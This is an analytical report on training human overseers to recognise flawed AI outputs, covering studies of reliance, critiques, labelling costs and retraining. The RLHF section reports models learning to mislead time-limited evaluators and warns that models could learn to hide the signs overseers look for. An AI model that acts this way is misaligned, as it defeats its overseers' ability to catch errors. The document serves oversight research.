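If flawed AI answers, code, summaries and research reports look different from sound ones, overseers might learn to recognise the flawed ones from labelled examples, as Hegdé's novices learned to recognise visible cancers. Flawed outputs correspond to abnormal cases, so rejecting one is a hit and rejecting a sound output is a false alarm.

### How many errors people catch without training

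In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They overrode about 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the right advice. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, and an unbiased judge with that d′ would correctly classify 56% of an equal mix of right and wrong advice. Some participants also saw explanations, or separate advice based on each type of data. These additions led people to follow the advice more often but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Even participants who saw both additions were right about whether to follow the advice only 67% of the time, whereas following it every time would have been right 75% of the time.

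Skill at the underlying task only partly protects people from accepting flawed AI outputs. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a similar result from a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, who did worse with wrong AI advice than with none. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

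Language models sometimes present false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered this. Of those, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and only 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Participants could describe only the errors they noticed, so the survey doesn't cover errors convincing enough to be missed.

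### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn from feedback alone when an AI system makes mistakes. In an online game, objects moved along an assembly line and a system named Marvin classified each as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost for overriding Marvin. The researchers chose at random which kinds of object were defective, so players had to learn where Marvin failed instead of learning to spot defects themselves.

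Players learned simple patterns in the AI's errors well. For example, one player worked with an AI called Marvin that was wrong about every small circle. The player at first overrode it only on small red circles and lost money on small blue ones, but by about the 45th round had worked out that colour made no difference.

Players earned less when Marvin's errors fell into two separate groups, or when the objects had more features to consider. They had even more trouble when some errors were scattered outside the error-prone group. Players' decisions improved steadily if Marvin failed on most objects in one group and never elsewhere. If it also failed on 15% of the other objects, only about half of the players made the best choice, and practice barely helped. The payments may explain part of this, because the extra errors reduced the average earnings from accepting Marvin's answer outside the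 error-prone group from four cents to one. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so typical users may learn more slowly.

Unlike Marvin's errors, those of real systems seldom follow a rule that someone has written. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people still misjudged which topics an AI system was strong or weak on after 16 rounds of feedback. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people used an AI assistant to judge whether videos showed stalled blood vessels. Afterwards, 72% did not know or were unsure what types of errors the assistant made. Most thought it made equal numbers of errors on stalled and flowing vessels, even when the researchers had tuned it to make one type of error more often.

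### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Carefully chosen practice examples might speed up this learning. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested this idea with 150 online workers in three groups. The workers answered questions about short passages and could let a simulated AI system answer for them. The system was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others.

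The main teaching group answered nine practice questions. After each one, they saw the right answer and the system's answer, studied two related examples, and wrote down a lesson. During the test they could reread their lessons but could not see the system's answers, so they could not spot flaws in those answers and could only use what they had learned about topics.

The taught workers scored 58.2 out of 100, against 57.6 for an untaught group that could see the system's answers. Half of the taught workers had drawn the right lessons, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. The higher scorers may have been more careful workers from the start. Others wrote lessons that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians.

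In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) compared a full course with one closer to feedback alone. People judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, with help from an AI detector. In both courses, they judged practice images and then learned whether they and the detector had been right. The full course added written rules about when to rely on the detector, with further examples.

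| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the detector, no course | 77.2% |
| People with the detector, after practice with feedback | 80.4% |
| People with the detector, after practice with feedback and rules | 82.6% |

Only the full course was reliably better than no course. However, the 2.2-point gap between the two courses is within the margin of error, and the researchers chose the practice images for each course differently. The experiment therefore does not show that adding the rules to the feedback helped. All the groups, including the untaught one, had read a summary of the detector's accuracy on different kinds of image.

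The full course made no difference when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They got 75.0% right without the course and 74.4% with it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that this was partly the wrong test, because someone may correctly distrust the model's answer but not know the right one. They asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each question, before and after reading about its strengths and weaknesses.

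Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting when the model would fail, but the results varied greatly by topic. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the weaknesses taught, so part of the gain may have come from a general change in people's willingness to use the model. People saw the same questions both times, and no untaught group took the test twice.

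Descriptions of where a model fails also helped 225 participants in three domains to correct its failures, according to *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). But someone who knows that a model is weak at arithmetic knows only which answers to check, and still cannot recognise a wrong sum by looking at it.

### Learning to distrust the source

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of outcome feedback on a language model's answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to give false information. After each conversation, students answered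 the question again and then learned the right answer.

For the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students it persuaded on the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Feedback therefore taught students to distrust a bad assistant, though not nearly enough, while students without feedback did not learn to distrust it. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people given feedback followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

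On the fifth question, the assistant was right for about half of the students, whatever its record, so students could do better only by judging its argument. Their accuracy did not improve; it was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards. The assistant persuaded 82% of students when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be chance. In signal detection terms, feedback had moved students' cut-off for accepting advice but left their d′ at about zero.

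This is a harsh test of the method, because four answers with feedback are too few to learn even a strong cue, by the rough calculation made earlier for mammograms, and few deployed models are instructed to mislead their users. But the result shows that here, as in the lessons on AI-generated faces, people can seem more skilled when they have only become less trusting.

No published study appears to have trained overseers by outcome feedback alone on the outputs of current frontier models, the most capable AI systems available. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and the teaching studies used older or simulated systems. There also seem to be no published trials of such training for code review, fact-checking or medical advice. The case for the method therefore depends on what researchers know about the flaws.

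### Why the method might carry over

Feedback can teach people to recognise flaws only if flawed outputs differ from sound ones in some regular way, and some do. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that simple measurements of an answer's position in a numerical map of meaning identified 73% to 76% of language models' fabrications, where chance was 50%. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that certain kinds of bugs recur across many studies of AI-written code. These results suggest that errors are not entirely random, though a reader may not be able to see what a computer measures.

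Even a weak cue could help an overseer decide what to check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the overseer has time to check 200 thoroughly. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 flawed outputs. If they choose the 200 that look most suspicious, they will find about 28 with a d′ of 0.3, and about 51 with a d′ of 1, roughly what radiologists achieve after viewing a mammogram for half a second. This assumes that a thorough check always finds the flaw.

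Overseers also might not need to describe what they notice, since Hegdé's novices learned from only a sound after each correct answer. It is less clear whether people can sense an AI error that they cannot identify. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read accurate and hallucinated text. The recordings reliably predicted which content was hallucinated only when the reader had correctly recognised it. This does not support the idea that readers sense errors they fail to recognise. People who had practised on hundreds of labelled errors might respond differently, as radiologists respond to mammograms that mean nothing to a novice.

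### Why it might not

Many flaws leave no visible sign. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes code that calculates part of a year's insurance premium by always dividing by 365, when the industry's convention is to use the actual number of days. The code runs and looks sensible, and only someone who knows the convention can tell that it is wrong. AI reviewers caught from none to all of these bugs, depending on how much they could infer from the code. The study did not test human reviewers, but they would lack the same information. An invented reference can also look just like a real one until someone searches for it.

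When experts can name a flaw, telling people to look for it is usually a quicker way to teach them than feedback training. Feedback does teach people what to check. A programmer who has missed several day-count errors will start looking for them, but a checklist could teach the same lesson in one sentence.

The signs of error also change from one model to the next. Stringham and colleagues sorted school maths problems by skill and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. At least four of the five weaknesses that GPT-3.5 users could have learned therefore no longer applied, and most of GPT-4o's errors were too scattered across skills to teach in this way. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that an update can make a system more accurate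 but its users less accurate, if it introduces errors where they have learned to trust it.

Overseers could practise again on each new model's outputs if someone had labelled them. Some skills may also stay useful longer than a list of topics a model handles badly. Russell and colleagues' experts recognised articles from models they had never used, though they were judging whether an AI wrote each article, not looking for mistakes.

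Training a model can also remove the signs of error without removing the errors. Developers often train language models to produce answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers within a time limit (for example, three to ten minutes). After RLHF, the model was no better at answering questions about a text or solving programming problems, but it was better at convincing people it was right, although nobody had told it to mislead them. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

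This is the most serious objection, because the process works directly against the cues that overseers would learn. The evaluators were short of time and had not trained on labelled errors, so with practice they might have noticed signs that they missed. Answers designed to please might also have distinctive signs, but no one seems to have tested this. But if a developer used the trained overseers' approval to train the next model, that model could learn to avoid the signs they had learned to notice. The developer would have to keep at least some overseers' judgements out of training.

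Feedback training therefore looks more promising for helping overseers decide which outputs to check thoroughly than for replacing those checks. It is most likely to work for errors that recur and are visible in the output, in a system that will stay in use long enough to make the practice worthwhile.

### AI-written critiques

The main alternative to training overseers is to give them a critique written by an AI system. The system can check an argument step by step and identify the mistake, so this method does not depend on the flaw having a recognisable look. Overseers also do not need weeks of practice when a new model arrives.

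In the best-known experiment, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they also saw a model's critiques. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites this result but cautions that the task was fairly simple. The gains look smaller on harder material. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged a small model's answers to maths questions from China's university entrance exam. Their judgements were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's original answers. When people judged the model's critiques instead, their accuracy was 56%.

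AI critics can find errors that people would not look for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist noted that an AI reviewer had found a possible error in the raw code, which a human reviewer would not have opened. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that two models working together found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and also flagged problems with the content that human reviewers had missed. The models did so only when instructed to look for errors, and tended to copy existing mistakes while updating the guidelines.

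But critics miss errors too. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), six models searched real conversations for hallucinations, and even the one that found the most missed nearly 30%. Readers can also miss corrections. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that most of the ways language models object to a false statement do not reliably convey to readers that it is inaccurate.

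Critiques may also make overseers' opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small study in which four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If such a critique were wrong, several overseers would make the same mistake. Checking a critique takes effort, and some of the scientists who assessed the AI reviews admitted that they had not gone through the code themselves, while others had asked another AI tool to do it.

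An assistant can argue against its own answer when the user seems too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), this reduced over-reliance among the most trusting users from 56% to 42%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, concludes that people who know that an AI system is usually right are hard to help.

No study appears to have compared critiques with feedback training directly, and the results above come from tasks too different to rank the two. Critiques have the stronger case for flaws that only reasoning or checking can reveal, because they have at least helped people in experiments. But overseers still need to be skilled. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI help outperformed people alone in 85% of studies. On average, however, people with AI help did slightly worse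 than the better of the person or the AI working alone, which suggests that people often accept bad AI advice or reject good advice.

Feedback might help overseers decide whether to accept an AI critic's objections, which can themselves be wrong. Trainees could accept or reject each objection and then learn whether it was valid. Researchers would need to test them afterwards on new critiques, including many valid ones, to check that they had not merely become more suspicious of the critic.

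## How much labelled outcome data overseer training would need

No trials of feedback-only training for overseers of current AI systems have been published, so any estimate of the data they would need has to come from other skills, where the amounts vary widely. Novices learned to find visible abnormalities in medical images after feedback on several hundred to about a thousand answers. Training people to detect the faint texture that radiologists pick up at a glance brought little lasting gain, even after feedback on 6,480 answers. Chick sexers may have judged up to 200,000 birds before reaching 95% accuracy.

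A reasonable starting point is 500 flawed outputs and 500 sound ones, a total of 1,000, which is at the top of the range for visible abnormalities. That number is optimistic because it assumes the flaws are visible and look alike, as large breast masses do. Five hundred flawed answers might include 200 invented references but only five wrong unit conversions, and five are probably too few to learn from. Flaws with much fainter signs will need far more than 500 examples.

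| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed examples for training | 500 | Half of 1,000, the top of the range for visible abnormalities |
| Sound examples for training | 500 | The even mix that Hegdé used |
| Share of outputs that are flawed | 10%, 1% or 0.1% | Illustration only |
| Time to check one output thoroughly | 20 minutes | A guess; a long proof could take weeks |
| Time for a trainee to judge one output | 2 minutes | A guess |
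| Full-time work | 40 hours a week, 1,800 hours a year | Rounded |
| Accuracy of the checks | Perfect | Unrealistic, and relaxed further on |

### What rarity costs

Someone has to find the flawed outputs before a trainee can practise on them. The number of outputs to check is the number of flawed examples needed, divided by the share of outputs that are flawed.

| Share flawed | Outputs to check for 500 flawed ones | Hours of checking | Years of full-time work |
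|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | about 1,700 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 50,000 | about 16,700 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | about 167,000 | 93 |

Collecting errors takes more checking as the AI system improves, but any number of trainees can share one archive. If 100 overseers share the 1% archive, the checking needed to build it comes to 167 hours per overseer, and each spends another 33 hours judging 1,000 examples. Some organisations already check many outputs thoroughly, and they can build an archive with little extra work if they keep each original output with its verdict.

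The trainee's time also limits the method. At two minutes each, 200,000 judgements would take about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. A chick sexer can make that many judgements because a glance at the bead takes half a second.

### Enriched sets and inserted flaws

An enriched set with equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs lets a trainee see 500 flaws without judging 50,000 outputs. The checkers must still examine all 50,000 to build the set, unless they have a quick way to find likely flaws. Suppose a second AI model flags 5% of all outputs and catches 60% of the flawed ones. If 1% of all outputs are flawed, 12% of the flagged ones will be. The checkers then need to examine only about 4,200 flagged outputs, which takes 1,400 hours instead of 16,700.

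The filter also determines what the trainees learn, because they never see the 40% of flaws it misses. Those are the flaws the organisation most needs people to catch.

Inserting flaws takes even less time. A trainer takes an AI output and changes a number, reverses a condition in the code or adds a false reference. The trainer knows the label immediately and can show the trainee exactly where the flaw is. Nobody needs to check these outputs first, because they will be flawed either way. If inserting a flaw takes 20 minutes, inserting 500 takes 167 hours. Finding 500 sound outputs takes about another 168, so the whole set takes around 335 hours, a fiftieth of the time needed to find natural flaws when 1% of outputs have them.

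Inserted flaws may not resemble real ones. People insert the errors they can think of, which are often errors they would already catch. An edit can also leave traces, such as a sentence in a slightly different style, and trainees may learn to spot those instead of the flaw. Real errors also affect what comes later in the same work. When OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, a sign error in one of them also broke a construction that two others relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). If a trainer flipped a sign in a finished proof, the following lines would no longer match it, and a trainee could catch the error by noticing the mismatch.

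A trainer can reduce this problem by inserting the flaw early in the output and letting the model write the rest. The safest precaution is to train on inserted flaws but test on natural ones.

Training on any set enriched with flawed outputs also distorts the overseer's cut-off for flagging. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, ten of them flawed, an overseer with a d′ of 1 who has learned to expect flaws half the time will flag about seven of the flawed outputs and about 305 sound ones. Learners in Raat and colleagues' study developed a bias of this kind. After months of seeing few flaws at work, the overseer may instead flag too little and miss more flaws, as people do when targets are rare.

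Inserting flaws into the daily work could counter that drift. If an overseer judges 100 outputs a day, one of them flawed, five inserted flaws would raise the share of flawed outputs from 1% to nearly 6%. Over a year of 220 working days, they would provide about 1,100 flawed examples with prompt feedback, more than twice the initial training set. Someone would have to remove every inserted flaw before anyone used the output.

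### What it costs to test the training

To test whether its training works, an organisation needs more flawed examples that the trainees have not seen. The next table shows how many judgements of flawed outputs a trained group and an untrained group must each make to detect a given rise in the hit rate. It assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, and independent judgements.

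| Hit rate without and with training | Flawed examples per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many examples. Both groups can judge the same outputs, but if 1% of outputs are flawed, finding even 356 natural flaws takes 35,600 checks, or about 11,900 hours. The test thus takes almost as much checking as the training set. Measuring retention a month later requires new examples.

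The test must also include sound outputs, to check that people have not merely become more suspicious. Detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 30% to 40% requires another 356 sound outputs per group. These are easy to find, since nearly every output is sound.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each person judges 36 flawed outputs, and differences between people account for 5% of the variation in the answers, each group needs 2.75 times as many judgements, or about 27 people instead of ten.

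### When the labels are wrong

Suppose the checkers give 10% of outputs the wrong label, at random. A judge who is right 90% of the time will agree with the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), so the judge will appear 82% accurate. A perfect judge would score 90%. Wrong labels also make improvement harder to see. A real rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% looks like a rise from 58% to 66%, and detecting it takes 577 judgements per group instead of 356.

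Wrong labels also slow learning. By the rough calculation used earlier for mammogram cues, a trainee needs about 56% more examples to notice a useful cue when 10% of the labels are wrong than when all are correct, and about six times as many when 30% are wrong.

Wrong labels do far more damage when flaws are rare. If 500 of 50,000 outputs are flawed, a checker who errs 10% of the time will label 450 flawed outputs and 4,950 sound ones as flawed. If a trainer used these labels to build the "flawed" half of a training set, most of the examples in that half would be sound. Repeating the check on everything still labelled flawed solves much of the problem, if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated.

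| | Really flawed | Really sound |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flawed after one check | 450 | 4,950 |
| Still labelled flawed after two checks | 405 | 495 |
| Still labelled flawed after three checks | about 365 | about 50 |

The extra checks add only about 2,100 hours to the original 16,700, but the archive loses more than a quarter of its flaws, and 12% of the labels it keeps are still wrong. The professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed saved work in a similar way by dissecting a chick only when they disagreed about its sex.

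Checkers often make related mistakes, and automatic tests make the same mistake every time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, in which a model writes a fix and tests decide whether it works. Experts chose the 500 from 1,699 candidates, with three people reviewing each, to exclude problems with faulty tests. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that when at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A code reviewer who rightly accepted a fix without that name would be told they were wrong.

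The engineers looked only at problems that the model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate applies only to those. But they found about 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is faulty.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. If each review took 20 minutes, the engineers' reviews alone would have taken nearly 480 hours.

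Some of these tests reject correct code, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named weak checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. The best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are fair, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

These figures are not label error rates, because a broken task still labels some outputs correctly. Repairing a test also corrects the labels of every output for that task, whereas a mistaken human verdict affects only one output. But an output can pass a test and still be wrong, so a trainer who uses test results as labels should first have engineers check a sample of them.

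### Which outputs get a label soon

AI outputs differ enormously in how soon anyone can find out whether they were right. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Output | Source of the label | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program | Minutes or hours, once the proof is in code | The code may prove something else |
| Tested code | Automatic tests | Minutes, or months for bugs the tests miss | Tests can be too strict or too weak |
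| Forecast | The event | Days to years | A good forecast can fail by chance |
| Research claim | Expert review or repetition of the work | Months to years | Experts disagree, and few people repeat studies |
| Advice | What happens to the person who follows it | Weeks to never | Nobody sees what other advice would have led to |

A forecast has a clear outcome but gives noisy feedback. If a model correctly puts the chance of an event at 80%, the forecast will still look wrong one time in five. An overseer would need the outcomes of many forecasts to learn which ones rested on poor reasoning. Feedback on medical advice is also noisy, because a patient may recover despite a bad recommendation or get worse after a good one.

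Labels can be uneven even within one field, as OpenAI's October mathematics release shows. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a version, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had supplied a Lean certificate for every result in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

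For the rest, the label depends on experts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others, some for problems with statements or citations as well as proofs. These 17 are 2.4% of the release. At that rate, collecting 500 flawed manuscripts would require about 21,000 manuscripts in total. The true rate is probably higher, since these are only the faults that surfaced within days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

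Expert labels can also change. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that in February the company's staff thought their model's answer to one of ten research problems was probably correct. Within a week, after comments from other mathematicians, they believed it was wrong. A trainer who had used the first verdict would have rewarded trainees for accepting a flawed proof.

Even a formal check can test something other than what the overseer has to judge. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the Lean code matched the original problems. The code can also differ from the written proof. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code did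 not follow the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but even if it does, that is no evidence that the written proof, which a human overseer would read, is sound.

Formal labels are becoming much faster to produce. Quanta Magazine reports that a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. A mathematician first claimed another proof in 2013. It grew to over 500 pages and was formally verified only in November.

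Researchers could study overseers by asking mathematicians now for their first impressions of the manuscripts without a Lean version, then comparing those impressions with the formal checks as they arrive. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. The comparison could show whether manuscripts that provoke this reaction contain more errors. The thousands of unsuccessful attempts might be even more useful for training, because some presumably contain convincing arguments that fail. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems that its model could not solve.

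Labels are easiest to get for work that a program can check reliably, such as formal proofs, but that work has the least need for human overseers. The case for training overseers on formal proofs therefore depends on whether the skill carries over to arguments that no program can check, and nobody has shown that it does.

### How often training would have to be repeated

Overseers may need retraining because people forget and models change. Retraining after forgetting mainly takes the trainee's time, because an overseer can practise again on an existing archive. The skill of judging mammograms at a glance faded within 7 to 10 days, while learning explicit cues for AI-generated faces still helped after 20 days. If one session a week is enough, a session of 50 judgements at two minutes each would take about an hour and 40 minutes.

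A change of model can require new labels, which cost much more. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives one measure of how often the leading model changes, using a capability index that combines many tests. The index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

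If every new leader made the old cues useless, an organisation would need a new archive about 7.4 times a year.

| How often the cues go stale | Hours a year, natural flaws at 1% | Hours a year, inserted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 16,700 | 335 |
| Every seven weeks | 124,000 | 2,500 |

If the archive used naturally occurring flaws, 60 people would have to check outputs full-time for seven weeks to finish it, by which time another model would just have overtaken the one they were checking. Each overseer would then spend 33 hours training on the archive, or about 12% of their working time over the next seven weeks. These figures exclude tests of whether the training worked.

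Seven weeks is probably too pessimistic for most workplaces. An organisation may use one model for a year, even if other models top the index during that time. A new leader may also make much the same mistakes as the model it replaces, particularly if the same company built both. Some changes of leader may not be real improvements. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 by about two points in March 2025, but the margins of error for the two scores overlap.

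Cues can also become unreliable sooner than one would expect from the index, which measures how many tasks a model can do but not what its mistakes look like. A company can update a model without renaming it, and a new prompt or search tool can change a model's errors even if the model itself hasn't changed.

An organisation could measure staleness directly by testing its trained overseers on outputs from the old model and the new one. To detect a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 60%, it would again need 356 flawed outputs from each model, all of them fresh. If the new model's flaw rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, finding its flawed outputs would take twice as much checking, or about 24,000 hours for the test alone.
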